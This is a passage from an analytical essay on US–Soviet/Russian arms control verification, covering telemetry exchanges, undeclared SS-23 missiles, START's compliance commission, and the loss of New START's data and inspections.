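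Russia would probably have rejected a random choice for the same reason that it rejected START's rules. The United States also had telemetry to protect. Before approving New START, the Senate required the president to certify that Russia would receive no telemetry from missile defence interceptors or satellite launches.

Smith (2020), who had analysed the treaty for its opponents as a Senate intelligence staff member in 2010, made a broader criticism in *Verification After the New START Treaty*. He pointed out that New START let a side test a missile with many warheads, deploy it with one and count it as one. That side could then add warheads quickly in a crisis. Smith wanted to restore both the full exchange of telemetry and START's practice of counting each missile by its tested capacity. His criticism is compatible with Gates's point, which concerned the limits the treaty contained. Smith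 objected that those limits left out the capacity that telemetry helps to measure.

Supporters defended the exchange as a way to build confidence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that START's original reasons for sharing telemetry no longer applied and called the new provision "a nice win for transparency". Semenov doubted that the exchange was particularly useful even for building confidence and thought its main use was to win over the Senate. American analysts could not have learned much about the missiles that worried them most from one recording a year, chosen by the tester and cut off before the warheads separated.

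The exchange may have been more useful for keeping engineers and officials in practice. During the New START talks, a congressional contact told the Center that both countries were very short of people who remembered how to set up this kind of verification. Annual exchanges gave both countries a reason to keep the equipment working and stay familiar with the procedures, which would have made it easier to share more data under a later treaty that limited what missiles could carry.

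## How much confidence did these measures add, and where did they fail?

Cooperative measures could add confidence by exposing violations, discouraging governments from attempting them, or improving each side's estimates of the other's forces so that each had less reason to plan for the worst. There is good evidence that they improved estimates, some evidence that they discouraged cheating, and very little evidence that they caught a government cheating on a scale that mattered.

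### What the measures caught

Most of the problems these measures revealed came from carelessness. In 1993 the US government sent Congress a list of six Soviet violations of the INF Treaty. Hafemeister, who had worked on arms control treaties as a Senate staff member, reviews the list in *Presidential Report to the Congress* and concludes that none of the six mattered militarily.

In one case, Soviet crews moved missiles on their launchers between sites, which the treaty allowed only at repair and elimination facilities. The Soviet Union had reported nearly 200 of these journeys in notices the treaty required, so it was probably not trying to hide them. It changed its practice after the two sides discussed the journeys. It also corrected errors in its declared data in the summer of 1988. In another case, crews parked some SS-20s just outside two sites where they were going to destroy them,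 and redrawing the sites' boundaries resolved the problem.

American intelligence found the serious violations without much help from declarations. These included the SS-25 missile, a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and a Russian ground-launched cruise missile with a range that the INF Treaty banned. According to *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), a review by a senior State Department official, Russia began flight-testing the cruise missile in 2008. The United States raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and declared a violation in 2014. INF inspections had ended in 2001, so American analysts found the missile without them, but only after Russia had been testing it for several years.

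### The missiles nobody declared

The clearest failure of a data exchange involved the SS-23, a Soviet missile with a range of about 500 kilometres. The Soviet Union declared 200 of them when it signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, and raised the figure to 239 when the treaty took effect the following June. In October 1989 it announced that it had met its obligation to destroy them.

In March 1990 American officials learned from an East German news report that East Germany had some of the missiles too. Washington asked Moscow, which confirmed that it had sent missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, according to an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times (1990). American officials admitted they had not known. East Germany and Czechoslovakia had replaced their communist governments only months before, and without that change the missiles might have stayed secret for much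 longer.

Even then, the United States struggled to establish how many there were. In March the State Department said that Czechoslovakia alone had received 72. In September Hyde (1990), the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote in *The SS-23 Issue* that local officials had first suggested a total of about 100 and now put it below 50. He complained that Washington had to rely on their word. Later accounts put the total for all three countries at 72. According to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997), each received 24, two years before the treaty was signed.

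The treaty required each party to eliminate "its" missiles. The Soviet Union argued that the disputed missiles belonged to countries outside the treaty and had changed hands before signature. Hafemeister quotes the American response of 1991 that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith. The United States also found that the Soviet Union had "probably violated" the rules on elimination. This narrower charge concerned re-entry vehicles set aside for the three allies, which the Soviet Union had not destroyed in the required way.

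The Soviet legal argument about the missiles themselves was fairly good. American negotiators had never asked about such transfers, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing IA missiles that West Germany owned and controlled jointly with the United States. Hyde saw an important difference between the two cases, because the German missiles were public knowledge and Soviet negotiators had protested about them while keeping quiet about a similar arrangement of their own.

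Inspectors could have confirmed every entry in the Soviet list without learning about the 72 missiles, because the list covered Soviet missiles at Soviet sites. A direct question about transfers would have helped more than extra inspections of those sites, since the Soviet Union would have had to reveal the missiles or tell a lie that three other governments could expose.

Germany and the Czech Republic later destroyed theirs. In 1997 Bulgaria and Slovakia still had fewer than ten each, but the United States had secured the destruction of the parts needed to carry nuclear warheads.

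### How START's commission handled complaints

START had a much longer set of rules than the INF Treaty and, unsurprisingly, led to more disputes. Inspectors made their first visits, to check the initial data, between March and June 1995. Thirty-five of these visits were to American sites, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1997). At Vandenberg, a test range in California, Russian inspectors could not identify a covered object, and their American escorts did not let them measure it directly. The United States later concluded that the escorts had broken the treaty.

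Complaints went to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, where the parties had to settle them by agreement. The US State Department's *START Treaty Supplemental Documents* (2002) contain American statements from the commission's sessions, including some on these cases.

| Complaint or question | Response |
|---|---|
| Russian inspectors saw a dummy Poseidon missile at a naval museum in Washington that was missing from the data base | The United States said it had left it out by mistake and promised to add it |
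| Minuteman II and Minuteman III missiles had identical first stages | The United States put permanent labels on them, marked II or III |
| Russia insisted on treating the older Minuteman I as a Minuteman III | The United States disagreed, but the dispute had no effect on any limit |
| Covers hid the warheads on a Minuteman III | Escorts loosened the covers so that they hung over the warheads and showed their approximate shape |
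| Engineers had questions about telemetry recordings | The parties agreed which channels to use for questions and answers |

The United States was most worried about space rockets that used a missile's first stage. If these rockets did not count as missiles, analysts could lose track of missiles that could still deliver warheads. In September 1995 the parties confirmed that the rockets would continue to count as missiles of the original type.

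The commission also created at least one new cooperative measure. In May 1996 it recorded an understanding on how Russia could eliminate liquid-fuelled submarine missiles. Workers would drain the fuel, drill two holes through the main engine nozzle and leave the missile in view of satellites for at least 60 days.

Much of the commission's work was more routine. The Department of Defense lists agreements on the use of satellite navigation receivers and on the waters near submarine bases. The Acronym Institute reported that a session in June 1997 produced 13 documents, most of them about the size of the sites open to inspection.

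Some later complaints were more serious because they concerned warhead totals and the garage rule, which were central to START. Semenov, citing an American report from 2005, writes that US inspectors sometimes could not confirm how many re-entry vehicles a Russian missile carried. The United States also objected to the way Russia based some mobile missiles outside their restricted areas. But both governments kept discussing these complaints and kept the treaty working for its full fifteen years.

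Under New START, the United States and Russia had exchanged 25,449 notifications and carried out 328 inspections by 1 February 2023. No public total exists for open displays under the earlier START treaty, because the governments kept the requests confidential. Large numbers are only weak evidence of success, since a government can send thousands of accurate notices about the missiles it declares while hiding others.

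### How declarations changed estimates

The SS-20 is the clearest example of how a declaration affected intelligence estimates. The file released as the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988) includes a New York City Tribune article on an argument inside the American government. According to the article, which relied on unnamed officials, the CIA and the State Department had estimated that the Soviet Union had 550 to 600 SS-20s, but raised their estimate to 700 after the Soviet Union declared 650.

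The Defense Intelligence Agency kept its own estimate of 1,000 to 1,200 Soviet missiles. Its director reportedly refused to lower it, even under pressure from the defence secretary, because he had seen no new intelligence. A draft government-wide estimate was 950. Senator Jesse Helms used the higher figures to suggest that the Soviet Union was hiding up to 300 missiles, as reported in *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*.

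The high estimates rested partly on the Pentagon's belief that each launcher had at least one spare missile, which would mean at least two missiles per launcher. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 509 launchers and 654 missiles, about 1.3 per launcher. It could still have hidden some, but Ford's review of American compliance reports from 1984 to 2020 mentions the SS-23s in Eastern Europe and no secret force of SS-20s. The declaration was probably close to the truth, and the agencies that adjusted their estimates to it did better than the one that did not.

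Analysts who already expected the Soviet Union to lie had no reason to change their estimate when it declared a number. They needed other evidence, much of which came from inspectors who watched the missiles being destroyed.

For the SS-23, the declaration improved on an American estimate that was far too low. Hyde noted that a 1988 Pentagon publication had credited the Soviet Union with more than 75 of the missiles, while the Soviet figure was 239. The United States learned from the data exchange of many missiles it had apparently not counted, even though the exchange left out 72 others. Hyde instead concluded, also with good reason, that American intelligence had been in no position to check the Soviet figure.

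Cooperation could also clear a government of a false charge. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from the seismic waves the tests produced. In 1987 American agencies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead, recalls that Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation.

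The following year American specialists took measurements at the Soviet test site. The estimates had not allowed enough for geological differences between the Soviet and American sites, which made Soviet explosions seem larger than they were. The United States withdrew the charge in 1990. Hafemeister had an interest in this outcome because his department had opposed the charge, but the withdrawal supports his account. However, the correction required Americans at the site, so it can't be credited to remote observation alone.

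### Did they deter cheating?

Nobody can count the violations that a government considered and rejected, so the closest thing to a test is comparing how the same government behaved under treaties with different checks.

Ford wrote in 2020 that Russia had consistently complied with START, the Moscow Treaty and New START. Leniency is unlikely to explain this judgment, since the same paper accuses Russia of violating agreements on intermediate-range missiles, chemical weapons and conventional forces. While Russia was developing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, that treaty no longer had inspections, but START and then New START still had working data exchanges and inspections. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if checks deter cheating.

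Russia's motives could explain it just as well. Ford reports that by 2004 Russia openly wanted to end or change the INF Treaty. But its strategic forces had been shrinking with age, so limits on them were less of a burden. Ford also reports that Russia complied with the Moscow Treaty, which had no verification measures of its own. This suggests that Russia's interests mattered at least as much as its fear of detection.

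### A limit without a data base

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 capped deployed warheads without defining which ones counted. The United States counted only those it called "operationally deployed", so it could meet the limit by taking warheads off missiles and storing them. Semenov says Moscow and Washington disagreed about the counting rules and that this left the United States with a large breakout capacity.

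START's data exchange continued until December 2009, but it recorded the warheads attributed to each missile, not those actually loaded, under counting rules described in the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START*. Suppose a country has 100 missiles with eight attributed warheads each and removes four from every missile. START's database could still list 800 warheads, while the country claimed 400 under the Moscow Treaty. Satellite images would show the same 100 missiles whether they carried 800 warheads or 400.

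After START expired, the two sides went fourteen months without any required data exchange. Semenov writes that the Moscow Treaty would have been impossible to verify on its own. Jon Kyl, a Republican senator who later voted against New START, warned in November 2009 that the United States would lose "a significant source of information", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. His warning is good evidence that START's data were useful, because he was hard to please on arms control.

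### How New START's information stopped

New START lost its checks one at a time, which makes it possible to see roughly what each contributed.

| Period | Data and notices | Inspections | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 to March 2020 | Yes | Yes | The full system |
| March 2020 to February 2023 | Yes | No | Declarations, which satellites could partly check |
| 2023 to February 2026 | Almost none | No | Satellites, and notices of missile launches |
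| After 5 February 2026 | Almost none | No | Satellites without the treaty's protection |

The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections by agreement in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding its own data update that spring. The State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) set out further steps on 1 June. The United States stopped reporting the location and status of its missiles and launchers, stopped sharing telemetry and barred Russian inspectors. It called these steps lawful because it considered Russia's suspension invalid. They were meant to put pressure on Moscow, but they also reduced what Russia knew about American forces.

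Outside researchers lost less in 2023 because they had received little data under New START. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a site run by the analyst Pavel Podvig, explains that the treaty barred the United States from publishing Russia's detailed data. START had allowed much more disclosure. Under New START, each country could release only its own totals for deployed missiles and bombers, deployed warheads and all launchers. In May 2023 Washington published its own three figures and none for Russia.

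In September 2025 Russia proposed that both sides keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the United States did not respond. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. Neither arrangement would have restored the data exchange, so each side would have had to judge the other's restraint from its own intelligence.

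Satellites can still count silos, submarines and bombers, and they can photograph new ones under construction. Warheads are harder to count. If photographs show 200 missiles of a type that normally carries three warheads but has room for six, the force could have anywhere from 600 to 1,200 warheads. Under New START, the owner declared how many warheads were deployed at each base, and inspectors could choose a missile there and count its warheads.

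Schneider (2026) argues in *The INF Treaty and New START* that Russia may have used the absence of inspectors since 2020 to load more warheads, and could have thousands more nuclear weapons than most Western analysts estimate. He also reports that in 2026 the State Department said Russia had likely exceeded New START's central limits more than once in the last few years.

That finding shows that American intelligence could still reach a judgement without Russian data or inspectors, but only about what was "likely". If Russia did exceed the limits after the checks stopped, that is some evidence that the checks had deterred it. But the war in Ukraine had transformed relations by then, and Russia might have exceeded the limits anyway. The State Department's finding does not establish the much larger number of extra weapons that Schneider thinks possible. His estimate mainly illustrates how widely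 worst-case estimates can range when there is no declared figure to test them against.

### How much of the credit belongs to inspectors?

From 1988 onwards, the main treaties combined most of these measures with inspections, so it is hard to say how much confidence each one added. The Congressional Research Service describes verification as an interlocking web in which no treaty relies on a single provision. For example, inspectors reading serial numbers need a list to compare them with, and the list is more trustworthy because inspectors may visit.

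SALT II is the nearest case without inspectors. Semenov writes that both countries' forces stayed within its limits until the United States exceeded one in 1986, but this can hardly include the overall ceiling of 2,250, because the Soviet total was still about 2,500 in 1990. The Soviet Union seems to have kept its forces roughly level without making the reductions the treaty would have required.

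The limits still helped American planners. In testimony from the mid-1980s, the CIA projected about 12,000 Soviet strategic warheads by 1990 if SALT II's limits continued. It expected that the Soviet Union could have more without them, partly by keeping old missiles in service longer. The projection was high but not far off: START's data base later gave 10,271 for September 1990, though its rules undercounted bomber weapons. The limits and the satellites that could count launchers deserve most of the credit, because the two sides never updated SALT II's data base under a treaty in force.

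SALT II's problems arose where analysts needed the Soviet Union to reveal something satellites could not see, such as the weight of the SS-25. This is discouraging for cooperation without inspectors, but SALT II was a weak version of such cooperation. Its list of weapons gave no locations, and its telemetry clause did not specify which measurements the other side needed.

The nearly three years from March 2020 are a better test in one respect, because New START's data and notices continued in full while no inspectors travelled. American analysts could still compare declared launchers and bases with their satellite photographs. They mainly lost the chance to count the warheads on a chosen missile and read its serial number. But Russia had hosted inspectors for decades and expected them to return, so it may have declared its forces more honestly than a country that had never faced inspections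 would.

### Two readings of the same record

Schneider argues against these treaties on the grounds that Moscow cheated repeatedly over forty years and Washington was too ready to overlook it. He cites a bipartisan congressional commission's 2023 finding that over twenty years Russia had violated or failed to comply with nearly every major arms control agreement it had with the United States. His best example is the cruise missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records that the State Department found a violation in every annual report from 2014 to 2018. Russia kept the missile, and the treaty ended in August 2019.

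Better monitoring would not have solved that problem. Ranger's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* quotes a 1961 passage in which the American strategist Fred Iklé predicted it. Iklé argued that a government is deterred by what its victim might do in response, not by the risk of discovery alone. He also expected democracies to find it hard to respond.

The United States sometimes got a violation corrected after detecting it. When it found the Krasnoyarsk radar, it told Moscow that it would not conclude a strategic arms treaty (START) until the Soviet Union corrected the violation. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar was "a clear violation", and by 1991 workers were dismantling it. The United States had leverage because the Soviet Union wanted START, but it had much less over a Russian government that already wanted to leave the INF Treaty.

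Defenders point to the weapons the treaties eliminated. According to Hafemeister, under the INF Treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles able to carry 3,154 warheads, while the United States gave up 856 warheads. Paul Nitze argued in December 1987 that any missiles the Soviet Union kept in secret would soon lose their military value, because it could not test them, train crews on them or maintain their bases without being noticed. His argument is persuasive for a stockpile hidden in the Soviet Union, but less so for the SS-23s in Eastern Europe, which Soviet-allied armies kept without American intelligence noticing.

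The Luxembourg Forum defends START against Russian critics who complained that it revealed too much. Former defence minister Anatoly Serdyukov called the treaty "treacherous", and another politician said he felt humiliated by the American inspectors at Votkinsk. The forum replies that Russian inspectors had the same rights at a plant in Utah and that real trust comes only from openness. START's record only partly supports the second claim, since the two governments exchanged more information than ever before and still fell out.

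Both camps can cite the same 72 missiles as evidence. These missiles made up about 23 per cent of the 311 known SS-23s, so the Soviet declaration for that type was badly incomplete. They were also less than 4 per cent of all Soviet-made missiles of the kinds the treaty banned, and the Soviet Union destroyed the rest.
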